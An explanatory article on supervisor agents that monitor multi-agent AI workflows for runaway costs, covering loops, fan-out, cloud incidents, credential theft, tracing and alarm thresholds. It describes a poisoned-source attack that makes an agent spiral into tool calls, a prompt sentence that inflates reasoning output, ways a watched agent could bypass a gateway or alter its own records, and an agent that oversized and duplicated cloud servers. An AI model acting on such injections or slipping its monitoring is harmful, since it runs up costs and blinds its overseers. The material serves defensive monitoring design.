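# Supervisor agents that watch multi-agent workflows for cost spikes and other anomalies

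## What a supervisor agent does, and how agent costs run away

A supervisor agent is a program, usually including a language model, that watches other AI agents while they work and raises an alarm or steps in when their spending or behaviour looks abnormal. Agents need one because they call paid services without asking anyone, and a mistake that a person would notice after two or three tries can repeat thousands of times in an hour.

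An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a database query. The model replies with an action, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the record of the task, and calls the model again with the longer record. Each pass through the loop is called a turn. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the program stops it, but the basic design does not guarantee that the model will ever return a final answer.

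In a multi-agent workflow, several agents divide a task and pass work and messages to one another. If someone asks for a report on a competitor, one agent might search for documents, another extract the figures, and a third write the text. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, assigns the parts of the task and collects the results. A run is one execution of the whole workflow, from request to result.

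Companies that sell access to language models bill by the token, which averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. They charge for both the tokens that go into the model (input) and the tokens it generates (output), usually at a higher price for output. The input to each call, called the context, consists of the model's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the history of the task so far. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program calling it has to resend the whole history on every turn, which causes much of the trouble with agent bills.

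### Watching as a separate job

The orchestrator directs the task. The supervisor has no share in the task: it reads what the agents do and spend, compares that with what is normal or permitted, and acts on a mismatch by warning someone, correcting an agent or stopping it. (Some agent frameworks call the orchestrator itself a "supervisor", which is a different use of the word.)

The system in *SentinelAgent* (2025) is a fair example of how a supervisor agent divides its work. An event monitor collects traces in near real time. A trace is the ordered record of a run, including its model calls, tool calls, messages and errors. A second module, the risk responder, grades each problem by severity, confidence and potential impact, and writes an alert for the security staff. The alert names the agent or tool at fault, or describes the path the fault took if it runs through several.

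According to *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), building monitoring into every agent would raise development and maintenance costs and leave some agents better protected than others. The paper's stronger argument against self-monitoring is that an individual agent sees only its own part of the conversation. The paper's example is collusion among agents, but the argument applies at least as much to spending. If ten agents each make forty reasonable calls, only a component that monitors all ten can detect that the run has made four hundred.

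A separate watcher can also crash or stall. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a format in which agents and their watchers both report their state. If a watcher stops reporting, the coordinator (that scheme's counterpart to the orchestrator) should treat the silence as an event and respond, for example by confining the unwatched agents to a sandbox until the watcher is back.

The idea predates language models. In the 1990s, researchers built teams of agents from hand-written programs, and the teams failed in ways their developers had not foreseen. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2011), a paper on simulation work from that decade, describes teams of synthetic helicopter pilots and simulated soccer players that went wrong without any agent in the team detecting it. Each agent took silence from the others as a sign that all was well. Klein and Dellarocas (1999)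 proposed a shared exception-handling service, a "coordination doctor" that looks for signs of known problems across the whole system and prescribes fixes, so that ordinary agents need little beyond their normal behaviour. Specialised "sentinel" agents detected the problems. *An Experimental Evaluation of Domain-Independent Fault Handling Services in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Dellarocas and Klein, 2000) describes a trial that followed the proposal. Research papers still use the word "sentinel", and vendors sell much the same thing as "guardian agents".

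### Why cost grows faster than the number of turns

Suppose every call carries s tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions, and every turn adds c tokens to the history: the model's last action and whatever the tool returned. (The user's request counts as the first addition.) Turn k then sends s + ck input tokens. Over n turns the standing part comes to ns, and the history comes to c(1 + 2 + … + n), which equals cn(n+1)/2. The total bill is therefore for

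ns + cn(n+1)/2 input tokens.

The second term grows with n squared and soon makes up most of the total. With s = 2,000, c = 1,500 and a price of $2 per million input tokens, ten turns send 20,000 + 82,500 = 102,500 tokens and cost about $0.21. A hundred turns send 200,000 + 7,575,000 = 7,775,000 tokens and cost $15.55, about 76 times as much. The hundredth turn costs about $0.30, compared with less than a cent for the first, though it may do no more useful work.

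Providers reduce this cost with caching. When a call's input starts with the same text as a recent call, they charge less for the repeated text. The last column below uses an illustrative price for repeated text of one tenth the normal price.

| Turns | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with repeated text at one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102,500 | $0.21 | $0.05 |
| 20 | 355,000 | $0.71 | $0.13 |
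| 100 | 7,775,000 | $15.55 | $1.83 |
| 200 | 30,550,000 | $61.10 | $6.65 |

Caching at that rate cuts the 100-turn bill by nearly 90%, but the cost still grows faster than the number of turns, with 100 turns costing about 36 times as much as 10. The formula leaves out output tokens, which add to the bill, and it stops applying once the program trims or summarises old history to limit the context. After that, each turn costs about the same amount, which depends on how large the context has become.

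Dividing a task among several agents can lower the bill. In this example, five agents that take 20 turns each cost 5 × $0.71 = $3.55, compared with $15.55 for one agent that takes all 100 turns, because each of the five rereads only its own short history. The orchestrator's turns and the messages between agents add to the $3.55. But a multi-agent workflow loses the natural limit on the total number of turns, since any agent that can start others can raise that total.

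The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, gives a steeper example. In its 2026 list for applications built on language models, as quoted by the security news outlet SC Media, the cost per turn rises from roughly $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by turn 100. At $2 per million tokens, this means the context grows from 500 tokens to 250,000, or by about 2,500 tokens per turn, which is plausible for an agent that reads web pages or files. If the growth is steady, the session costs about $25. OWASP's concern is that each request stays within its budget and triggers no rate limit, while many long sessions together cost hundreds of dollars.

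The illustration belongs to an entry called "unbounded consumption", which covers applications that lack proper controls on how much they consume. The entry rose from tenth place in the 2025 list to sixth in 2026. OWASP bases its ranking on votes as well as incident data, so the rise is better evidence of growing worry than of growing losses. Invicti, a security vendor, says the entry was reworked to focus on cost asymmetry (a cheap request that is expensive to answer) and on the resources used by reasoning models, which generate long stretches of intermediate text before they reply. An attacker can exploit this by adding one sentence to an ordinary question. In a blog post quoted by SC Media, Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, gives the example of an instruction to doubt one's own reasoning from every angle, which makes the model generate far more text than the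 question needs.

### Loops and retries

Growing context makes a long run expensive, and the most likely cause of a long run is a loop, in which the agent keeps repeating an action, or a slight variation of it, without advancing the task. Each call may complete without an error, so an error counter can stay at zero. A loop can also involve two agents. If a writer agent sends drafts to a reviewer agent that keeps returning them with objections, and neither has a rule for stopping, they can continue indefinitely, with each exchange longer than the one before.

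A retry storm differs from a loop in that the calls fail. Retrying makes sense when a service is down for a second, so programmers build retries into several layers of the same system, sometimes without knowing about the retries in other layers. Suppose the software that connects to a tool tries a failing request three times, the agent calls the tool three times before giving up, and the orchestrator gives the task to three fresh agents in turn. The broken service then receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for a single task. The error messages also go into the agent's history, so later attempts cost more than early ones.

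The best-known case of 2026 seems to combine the two. It comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a special report that Google's incident-response business published in September. An accounting agent went into a runaway loop and made more than 15,000 high-cost API calls (requests to a paid service) in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The loop, which involved no attacker, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

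*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes what triggered the incident. The agent reconciled anomalies in a ledger at a global financial-services provider and had direct read and write access to the billing databases. It encountered a corrupted null value, an empty field where a figure should have been. It called a formatting tool to handle the record, but the tool failed, and the agent kept attempting corrections. Churchill writes for a company that sells agent services and credits these details to Mandiant's report, so they are second-hand. They do fit the pattern of a tool that fails and an agent that has no rule for when to stop retrying.

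Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is more than four per second. An expensive model rarely answers in a quarter of a second, so the agent was presumably making many calls in parallel, which would fit Churchill's description of the loop as recursive. The average price was about $3.33 per call, roughly eleven times the cost of the hundredth turn in the worked example above. Either the contexts were enormous or the calls went to something more expensive than a text model, but the accounts do not include enough detail to tell which. Neither Help Net Security nor Churchill explains how anyone noticed the problem, though that would be the most useful detail for designing a supervisor. At more than $800 a minute, a person who read an alert after 15 minutes would have found about $12,500 already spent.

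### Fan-out

Unlike a loop, which repeats one step, fan-out turns one request into many tool calls or sub-agents, each of which may produce more. Forcepoint warned, in research reported in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, that a simple request can set off tens or hundreds of downstream operations. A badly configured automation is enough to cause this. The number of operations grows exponentially with the depth of the task. If every source a research agent reads suggests five more topics, and the agent follows all of them to four levels, it makes 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 lookups.

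Forcepoint's researchers also simulated an attack in which they gave a research-assistant agent a poisoned source that added further "related topics" to every answer. The agent followed its instructions and investigated them, and without limits it made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second agent with a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker (code that halts a run automatically once a set condition is met) stopped after one call and $0.02.

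The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Singh told SC Media that the cap of 500 calls and the price of two cents were chosen for the demonstration, and that costs in a live system with no cap could keep rising. The source was a simulated lookup rather than a real website, and Forcepoint has not yet seen this attack in the wild. A strict enough breaker can easily stop a bad run after one call, but the reported comparison does not test whether the same settings would let a legitimate research task with thirty sub-topics finish. The simulation does show that an agent can follow its instructions and still spend without end, because the outside world controls how much there is to investigate.

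### Machines that are too big for the job

Agents can spend money on things other than tokens. For example, an agent with credentials for a cloud provider can rent servers, which keep costing money while the agent is idle.

The standard example is a scan of DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise using internet backbone technology. According to *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), it began on 9 May 2026, when an account presenting itself as a friendly AI agent asked the network's administrators to register it so that it could build an index of the network. The account gave a deadline of the following week, when its Amazon Web Services (AWS) key would expire.

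The operator had given the agent full access to AWS. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent chose five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers, to scan at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity for failures. It then reapplied its setup template several times, duplicating all of this infrastructure each time. Most machines on DN42 are small rented servers, and community members thought a $5-a-month server could have done the scan. The oversized design and the repeated setup together caused the DN42 bill.

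The operator noticed about a day later, when the $6,531.30 charge reached their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Logan Kelly, who writes for a vendor of agent controls, quotes the operator's message on the pull request: "i have stopped the agent, the cost too high". About an hour after that message, the DN42 mailing list received an email that reported the bill and included a request for donations.

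Kelly cautions, as many retellings do not, that the story relies on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own reports, because the original request is behind a sign-in and the email is missing from the public archive. DN42 members also toyed with the agent while it ran, including by trying "tarpits", which are traps that feed a language model endless material. It is unclear whether that added to the bill. The story is credible in outline and the mechanism is ordinary enough, but only one person has attested to the exact sums.

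A monitor that counted only tokens would have detected little wrong in this run, because the money was spent on machines. The first visible sign was the request to create them.

### Stolen credentials

The largest sums on record come from stolen keys, not malfunctioning agents. Someone obtains a key to a language model and makes calls that are billed to another party, which security researchers call "LLMjacking". A thief can sell a stolen key immediately because other people will pay for the calls, whereas mining cryptocurrency with a stolen cloud account requires setting up machines and running them for days before it makes money.

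InfoQ describes an incident that Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, made public on LinkedIn. Attackers extracted long-lived access keys from one of a three-person agency's rented servers and spent $14,000 in a single day on Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for calling language models. The agency's AWS bill was normally $10 or $15 a month. It had been experimenting with a chatbot on a small, cheap model and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock, where every model had been available by default since 2025, when AWS removed the switch for enabling models individually. As with DN42, the agency first learned of the spending from its credit card, because AWS's billing data can run up to a day behind.

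Professional thefts cost much more. Google's threat researchers and Mandiant responded to several in 2026, in finance, retail, technology and transport. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google as saying that charges in individual incidents passed $100,000 in a single day, and that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes the worst case with a published call rate, in which a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours (more than 17 a second) and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in token costs (about $2 a call).

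The thief was supplying Jet Night, one of several underground services that pool and resell stolen access, and those calls served its paying customers. Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of models whose legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. Google's researchers believe it could only profit at that price by using stolen keys. Again, we can only infer how the victim noticed. Jet Night has told its users about several outages, which Help Net Security attributes to victims who probably discovered the break-ins and cancelled their keys.

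Some of the thieves' methods bear directly on what a monitor can hope to see:

- One group that collected keys from public code repositories tested them with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts.
- In several incidents the victim had its AI services switched off, and the intruders switched them on. A company in that position has no record of normal use to compare with, though the activation is itself a clear signal.
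- Another intruder kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get round rate limits, and meanwhile read the victim's own billing page to follow the damage, according to Google's report as TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes it.

A supervisor that reads the traces of a company's own agents misses most of this, because the thief's calls never pass through the workflow. Every agent looks normal while the charges build up. The theft shows up only in the provider's count of calls and charges for the whole account, so a monitoring layer that leaves out that count misses the kind of theft that has caused the biggest losses.

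Some figures are less reliable. The most repeated comes from a Reddit user, who said someone had used a stolen key to run up a bill of $82,314.44 for Google's Gemini models on 11 and 12 February 2026, compared with a usual $180 a month. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) repeats the claim, which remains unverified. The underlying weakness is real. Truffle Security, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found 2,863 working Google keys in public web pages. Developers had put them there to identify their projects to services such as embedded maps, under older guidance that such keys were safe to share. When someone on the team enabled Gemini for the same project, the keys gained access to it without any notice. TechRadar's claim of bills reaching "six digits in six minutes" is also doubtful, because none of the Google cases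 it quotes supports that rate.

### Whose job it is to notice

In the DN42 and Bedrock cases, a card payment raised the alarm. The published accounts of the accounting agent and the resold keys don't identify an alarm. These few cases can't show how often monitoring succeeds, because a runaway that a monitor catches within minutes seldom makes the news. They do fit Singh's complaint, quoted by SC Media, that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and finance teams rarely review how an agent is designed. The people who see a surge in spending therefore can't tell what the agent was doing, and those who could are looking at logs that contain no prices.

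## Recording what each agent does and spends

A supervisor can trace a cost spike to the agent that caused it only if the record of each step includes both the action and its cost. Suppose the competitor report from earlier is produced by a search agent, an extraction agent and an orchestrator that writes the text itself. The trace might look like this, with invented token counts and prices.

| Step | Parent | What happened | Input tokens (from cache) | Output tokens (for reasoning) | Cost |
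|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Orchestrator runs | | | |
| 2 | 1 | Model call: plan | 3,000 (0) | 500 (300) | $0.0110 |
| 3 | 1 | Search agent runs | | | |
| 4 | 3 | Model call | 2,500 (0) | 200 (100) | $0.0070 |
| 5 | 3 | Web search: timed out | | | $0.0100 |
| 6 | 3 | Model call | 3,000 (2,500) | 200 (100) | $0.0035 |
| 7 | 3 | Web search: succeeded | | | $0.0100 |
| 8 | 3 | Model call | 11,000 (3,000) | 600 (200) | $0.0226 |
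| 9 | 1 | Extraction agent runs | | | |
| 10 | 9 | Model call | 8,000 (0) | 400 (200) | $0.0200 |
| 11 | 9 | Script on a rented machine, 15 minutes | | | $0.1000 |
| 12 | 9 | Model call | 9,000 (8,000) | 900 (500) | $0.0126 |
| 13 | 1 | Model call: final report | 5,000 (3,000) | 1,000 (400) | $0.0146 |

The parent column turns the list into a tree. Steps 4 to 8 belong to the search agent, which works for the orchestrator. Engineers call each row a span. A real span also holds a start time, a duration, the name of the model or tool, and the type of any error.

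The run cost $0.2113, nearly half of it for the rented machine. The failed search added $0.0135, because the search service charged for the attempt and the agent needed another model call before it could try again.

### Turning tokens into money

The example keeps the earlier prices of $2 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones, and adds $10 per million output tokens. A search costs one cent and the machine $0.40 an hour. If I is the total input, R the part of it read from the cache and O the output, a model call costs

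(I − R) × input price + R × cache price + O × output price.

Step 12 costs $0.0020 + $0.0016 + $0.0090 = $0.0126. Some providers also charge extra for writing text to the cache, which adds another term to the sum.

A program can easily count the same tokens twice. The input count should already include cached tokens, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does. A program that charges all 9,000 input tokens in step 12 at full price and then adds a charge for the cached ones gets $0.0286, more than double the true cost. Reasoning tokens, the intermediate text a reasoning model produces, can cause the same error, since the output counts in the example already include them.

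Under the OpenTelemetry standard, recording software is supposed to leave out a token count it can't obtain efficiently, as Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains. A supervisor should treat a missing count as unknown spending, because treating it as zero can make the most expensive agent in the system look free.

The supervisor has to track machines separately because they can stay on after the run ends. If the extraction agent never shuts its machine down, the trace ends but the charges continue at $9.60 a day, about 45 times the cost of the run. The supervisor therefore has to keep an entry open for every machine an agent starts until the provider confirms the shutdown.

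All these figures are estimates from a price list, which someone has to keep up to date. Storing the price used with each record helps keep later price changes from altering the calculated cost of old runs. The final check is the invoice. AWS's *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data* distinguishes it from the cost data behind AWS budgets and anomaly alerts.

### Adding up, and spending without an owner

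Adding the steps under each agent gives $0.0256 for the orchestrator's own calls, $0.0531 for the search agent and $0.1326 for the extraction agent. The sum should include only model calls, tool calls and machines, because OpenTelemetry also lets an agent's span carry token counts, and a program that adds up every span may count the same calls twice.

The tree works only if every request carries the run's identifier. If the extraction agent runs on another server and the orchestrator doesn't pass the identifier on, the trace store will show two seemingly unrelated runs, one costing $0.0787 and the other $0.1326. Greptime describes this break in traces when agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to outside services. Honeycomb, a company that sells a trace store, requires a conversation identifier on every span and says each agent in a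 workflow should have a unique name.

Totals by team or customer need further labels, which are easy to lose. Suppose a customer's 10,000 runs a month cost $2,113, and the program labels every model call with the customer's name but doesn't label the machine. The report shows $1,113 for the customer, and the other $1,000 goes into a pool with no owner. If the price of the machines then doubles, the pool grows but the customer's and team's totals don't change. Because the pool also contains everyone else's unlabelled spending, no one in particular has a reason to look into it. The unlabelled share of spending is therefore worth tracking as a separate measure.

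Labels can also be wrong. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that Bedrock fills in every field in its detailed call log except the caller's own labels. The caller's identity is therefore more trustworthy than the team name, and a simple query can total tokens by identity when labels are missing. But this separates agents only if each has its own credentials. Ordinary code should attach the team and customer labels, since a language model might omit or invent them.

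### Four places to keep the record

A builder can get a record of an agent's activity from the agent's own code, a gateway (a server that passes model calls on to the provider), the cloud provider's activity log, or the bill.

| Place | What it shows | Delay | Could the watched agent skip or alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own code | Every step the programmer chose to record, including local tools | Usually seconds | Yes, if it can edit the code or settings, or run commands on the same machine |
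| Gateway | Model, tokens, timing and errors of each call that passes through | Usually seconds | It can skip the gateway if it has a provider key; it can't alter the record without access to the gateway |
| Activity log | Who called which service and when, including machine launches; no prices and few token counts | About 5 minutes on average, not guaranteed | Not with ordinary permissions; administrator rights may let it change what the log keeps |
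| Bill | Charges for the whole account, with little about their cause | Up to 24 hours, sometimes longer | It can't alter the charges |

Records made in the agent's code are the most complete. The program around the model writes them, so a model that can only choose from a fixed list of tools can't change them, but an agent that writes and runs code on the same machine might be able to. Sending each record to a separate store, where the agent can add entries but not edit them, protects existing records but doesn't guarantee that the agent's program will report the next step.

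A blog post published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts OpenTelemetry, recommends sending traces in background batches so that tools don't have to wait for the monitoring. If the trace store is down, the team loses records but the agents keep working. That is sensible for debugging, but for a supervisor that enforces a budget, it means spending can continue without appearing in its records, so a gap in the records should raise an alert.

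A gateway is harder to tamper with, but it covers less. Wang (2026), writing for a company that sells gateways, says in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway doesn't give a complete agent trace, because local planning, retrieval and tool use may never pass through it. In the example, a gateway for model calls alone would miss both searches and the machine, which account for $0.12 of the $0.2113. It would also miss calls that go straight to the provider. The usual remedy is to keep the provider's key on the gateway and give the agents no key.

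Of the records that arrive quickly, the activity log covers the most. AWS's log, CloudTrail, records calls AWS receives from any client, so an agent can't avoid being logged by switching tools. InfoQ reports that a machine launch or a model call appears there within minutes, while its cost appears in billing data a day later. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes, which isn't guaranteed, and describes a way to check that delivered log files haven't changed. Keeping a copy in a separate account that no agent can access is safer still.

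The alerts on model calls that InfoQ recommends can miss some calls, because Bedrock accepts them at more than one address. CloudTrail records ordinary model calls to bedrock-runtime by default and at no extra cost. For calls to bedrock-mantle, the customer has to turn on logging and pay for it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. Even then, alerts that filter on the bedrock-runtime source name miss those calls, and Bedrock's detailed call log doesn't cover bedrock-mantle. A team that follows InfoQ's advice could therefore see no calls in the log and wrongly conclude that no one was calling a model.

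Token counts are also patchy. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that they appear in an extra entry, which Bedrock writes after the model finishes streaming a reply (sending it piece by piece). This entry has the same event name as the call itself, so counting entries by event name would count each streamed call twice and could set off a false alarm. The detailed call log holds token counts and full text for bedrock-runtime calls, but it is off by default.

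### How late the bill is

Cost Explorer, the AWS tool for viewing spending, refreshes its data at least once every 24 hours, according to AWS's *Enabling Cost Explorer*. But some data may arrive later, according to AWS documentation quoted in an answer to *how long does aws cost explorer take to update all data* on AWS's help forum.

AWS Budgets, which sends an alert when spending passes a set amount, relies on the same data. AWS updates it up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. AWS warns that customers may pass their threshold before the alert arrives, and setting a lower threshold doesn't make the updates more frequent.

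In November 2025, AWS sped up alerts from Cost Anomaly Detection, its tool for finding unusual spending. The tool used to compare an unfinished day with complete earlier days, which delayed alerts. It now compares rolling 24-hour windows each time new cost data arrives (AWS, 2025). Alerts can still be late because the cost data itself is delayed.

The Bedrock theft cost $14,000 in a day. At that rate, five minutes of delay costs about $49 and twelve hours costs $7,000. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends catching agents' cost surges within minutes, not days later on the bill.

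The bill is still worth reading because it includes charges that the other records miss. Comparing records is useful at every level. If the gateway counted 1,200 model calls in an hour and the activity log shows 1,900 for the same account, 700 calls bypassed the gateway, and either an agent or a thief has a key that can call the model directly. These comparisons won't reveal a message that one agent leaves for another in a shared file.

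### What OpenTelemetry standardises for agents

A supervisor that watches agents from several frameworks needs them to use the same field names. OpenTelemetry calls these shared names semantic conventions, and a working group has been writing them for generative AI since April 2024. Agent spans now have standard operation names for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow of several agents and executing a tool. The conventions also define fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model, the type of error, and counts of input, output, cached and reasoning tokens.

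For a call to a remote agent, the April 2026 text always requires only the name of the operation and the provider. Token counts are "recommended", so a tool can comply fully without reporting any. Builders have to add prices, teams and customers themselves. Wang's employer, for example, adds its own fields for cost.

The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for them in May, and the old page, *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now contains only a notice of the move. Wang reports that, as of 21 August 2026, the new repository had no official release and its status was still "Development", which means field names can change. Greptime considers it reasonable to build on the conventions anyway because the core concepts have settled. That seems right, provided the builder pins a version and tests each upgrade.

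*OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, shows why testing is needed. Groves reviewed the popular recording tools and found that some replace the standard field names with their own, while one sends token counts as text instead of numbers. When names don't match, the dashboard shows zero and reports no error. This is about the worst way for a cost monitor to fail, because zero spending never sets off an alarm. Groves says his ranking of the tools is personal, and the CNCF post's team uses Langfuse as its trace store in production, though he puts it in the bottom tier for rewriting the names. A simple defence is to run a small workflow of known cost every day and check that the expected amount appears.

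### Metrics, traces and private text

Traces record every step, so they are large and slow to search. A metric is a single number reported over time, such as dollars per agent per minute, and a program can check it every few seconds. The CNCF post advises using metrics for alerts and traces for debugging. It also recommends an alert when one session costs several times its agent's average, which requires a total for each session. The supervisor can keep that total itself, in a counter that it deletes when the run ends.

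Run identifiers belong in the traces rather than the metrics system, because a metrics server such as Prometheus stores a separate series of numbers for every combination of labels. Twenty agents with ten tools each make at most 200 series. If 5,000 runs a day each use six of those combinations and add their own identifier, the server gains 30,000 series a day, or 900,000 in a month. The CNCF post warns that this growth can crash the server. Agent and tool names are safe as labels because there are few of them. Whether customer names are safe depends on how many customers there are.

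Metrics also lose detail. OpenTelemetry's suggested token metric sorts calls into size ranges. One range runs from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens, so a call that grows from 20,000 to 60,000 tokens stays in the same range. Many teams save money on traces by storing only a sample, but a one-in-ten sample will probably miss a single runaway run. It is better to keep the token counts and costs of every run and sample only the text.

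That text is also the riskiest thing to store, since prompts, replies and tool results can contain customers' personal details or passwords. OpenTelemetry leaves it out by default. Builders who need it can put it in the trace, where anyone with trace access can read it, or store it separately with its own access rules and put only a link in the trace. Greptime says the standard recommends separate storage for sensitive or high-volume production systems. The CNCF post's team removes sensitive data from tool results before logging them, because people will search those logs during an incident. Labels need the same care, since the bedrock-mantle log copies the caller's labels word for word.

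A supervisor that checks only costs doesn't need the text of the agents' requests. It can detect that an agent keeps making the same tool call by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes that ordinary software computes from the text of each request. Identical requests produce identical codes. The software should include a secret key in the computation, because otherwise anyone who obtains the codes could recover a phone number by computing the code for every possible number.

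## Setting alarm thresholds for cost

A cost alarm compares a measure of spending with its baseline, the range of values the measure takes when the workflow runs normally. The threshold is the value at which the alarm goes off. Operators have to choose the measure before setting the threshold, because some measures look the same on a busy day as they do when the workflow is faulty.

### Which cost to watch

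Suppose a workflow completes 900 of its 1,000 daily runs. Each run makes ten model calls of 10,000 input tokens each, so a run costs $0.20 at the earlier price of $2 per million tokens. The example ignores output tokens and caching. The table compares an ordinary day with five days when something changed.

| Day | Total spend | Cost per run | Cost per completed task | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
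| Ordinary | $200 | $0.20 | $0.22 | 10,000 |
| Twice as many requests arrive | $400 | $0.20 | $0.22 | 10,000 |
| A tool returns longer results, which double the context | $400 | $0.40 | $0.44 | 20,000 |
| The orchestrator assigns every job twice | $400 | $0.40 | $0.44 | 10,000 |
| Only 450 tasks finish | $200 | $0.20 | $0.44 | 10,000 |
| 900 runs crash after two calls of 4,000 tokens | $34 | $0.03 | $0.34 | 6,100 |

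Total spend doubles on three of these days, including the one when the business grew. An alarm based on total spend would also miss the day when half the usual work failed. Cost per completed task (total spend divided by tasks completed) rises on every faulty day and stays flat when demand grows. Tokens per call then helps distinguish long contexts from extra calls.

Cost per completed task is the best single measure, but it needs a reliable test of completion, and an agent's own claim to have finished isn't reliable enough. It also lags on long runs, which accrue costs for hours before they count as complete, and it is undefined when nothing completes. Tracking cost per run as well covers those gaps.

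Failed work can account for a large share of spending. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares models and the programs that run them. In one of its coding configurations, the most expensive 5% of runs used about 83% of the tokens, and failed attempts accounted for almost all the token use. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) cites an earlier study, SWE-Effi, in which unsolved attempts used four times the resources of successful ones on average.

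An alarm also needs a lower limit, because a drop in spending can mean that runs are failing. In the last row of the table, spending falls by 83% on a day when nine in ten runs crash. In *ReproBench* (2026), a test of agents that reproduce software vulnerabilities, provider errors, timeouts and other infrastructure problems stopped 81 of the 450 runs, and those runs left no traces. The other 369 cost an average of $0.89 each. A monitor that divided the recorded cost by all 450 runs would have reported $0.73 per run, an apparent saving of 18%.

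### AWS's starting values

Concrete advice on thresholds is scarce. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends first collecting two to four weeks of baseline data, because detectors with too little history raise false alarms and people stop trusting them. It then suggests a warning at 2 standard deviations and a critical alert at 3 for measures such as tokens per session, tool call frequency and cost per completed task. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average.

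AWS also suggests fixed multiples for particular faults:

- 5 times the session average for tokens, as a sign of a reasoning loop
- 3 times the baseline rate for tool calls
- 2 times per hour for growth in an agent's stored memory
- 2 times the historical average for the cost of a multi-agent workflow

AWS calls these "reasonable initial thresholds" but gives no evidence for them, such as incident data or false-alarm rates. It is also unclear whether "session average" means the average over many sessions or the average step within one session, and the two would produce very different alarms.

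Two weeks of data include each weekday only twice and may not include a month-end, so a workflow that closes accounts each month needs a longer baseline. A change in model, prices or instructions can also make a baseline obsolete.

### How much normal runs differ

An agent can spend very different amounts on the same task. Setting a model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most likely next token, doesn't remove the variation. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) explains that a hosted model can still give different answers, and one different tool call changes the rest of the run.

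In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models four times each on the 500 software repairs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as much in extreme cases. Trivedi and Schmitt repeated each of their coding tasks ten times on each version of the code. The most expensive run in a group typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the cheapest, and it used more than twice as many in roughly 72% of groups. In one group, the runs ranged from 1.4 million to 10.6 million tokens.

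Other studies found less variation. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a median spread of 1.34 times between runs in the same setting. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a multi-agent research system that used 74 million to 97 million input tokens in each of five repeats of its main phase, at about $50 to $70 per repeat. Each repeat covers many experiments, so some of the variation probably averages out.

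Some of this variation is waste. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy improved modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while agents viewed and edited the same files more often in the expensive runs. If a baseline is built from such runs, some repetition will count as normal. Human estimates of difficulty are only a rough guide to what a task should cost. In the same study, 6.7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

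Costs vary far more when the tasks differ. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used coding agents in their daily work. The median session cost $0.61, the average was $9.70, and one session in a hundred cost $178 or more. A few very long sessions pulled the average up to 16 times the median. Individual requests within those sessions had a median cost of $0.33 and an average of $1.01. These were interactive sessions, some of which people left open for days, so unattended workflows may vary less. But skew is common. In *When Agents Fail*, average token use exceeded the median in 89 of 90 combinations of model, program and benchmark.

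### What a 3-standard-deviation rule does to these costs

The usual reasoning behind a 3-standard-deviation rule assumes that costs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), in which 0.135% of values lie more than 3 standard deviations above the average. A workflow with 10,000 fault-free runs a day would then raise 13 or 14 false alarms a day. Even that could be too many if real faults are rare.

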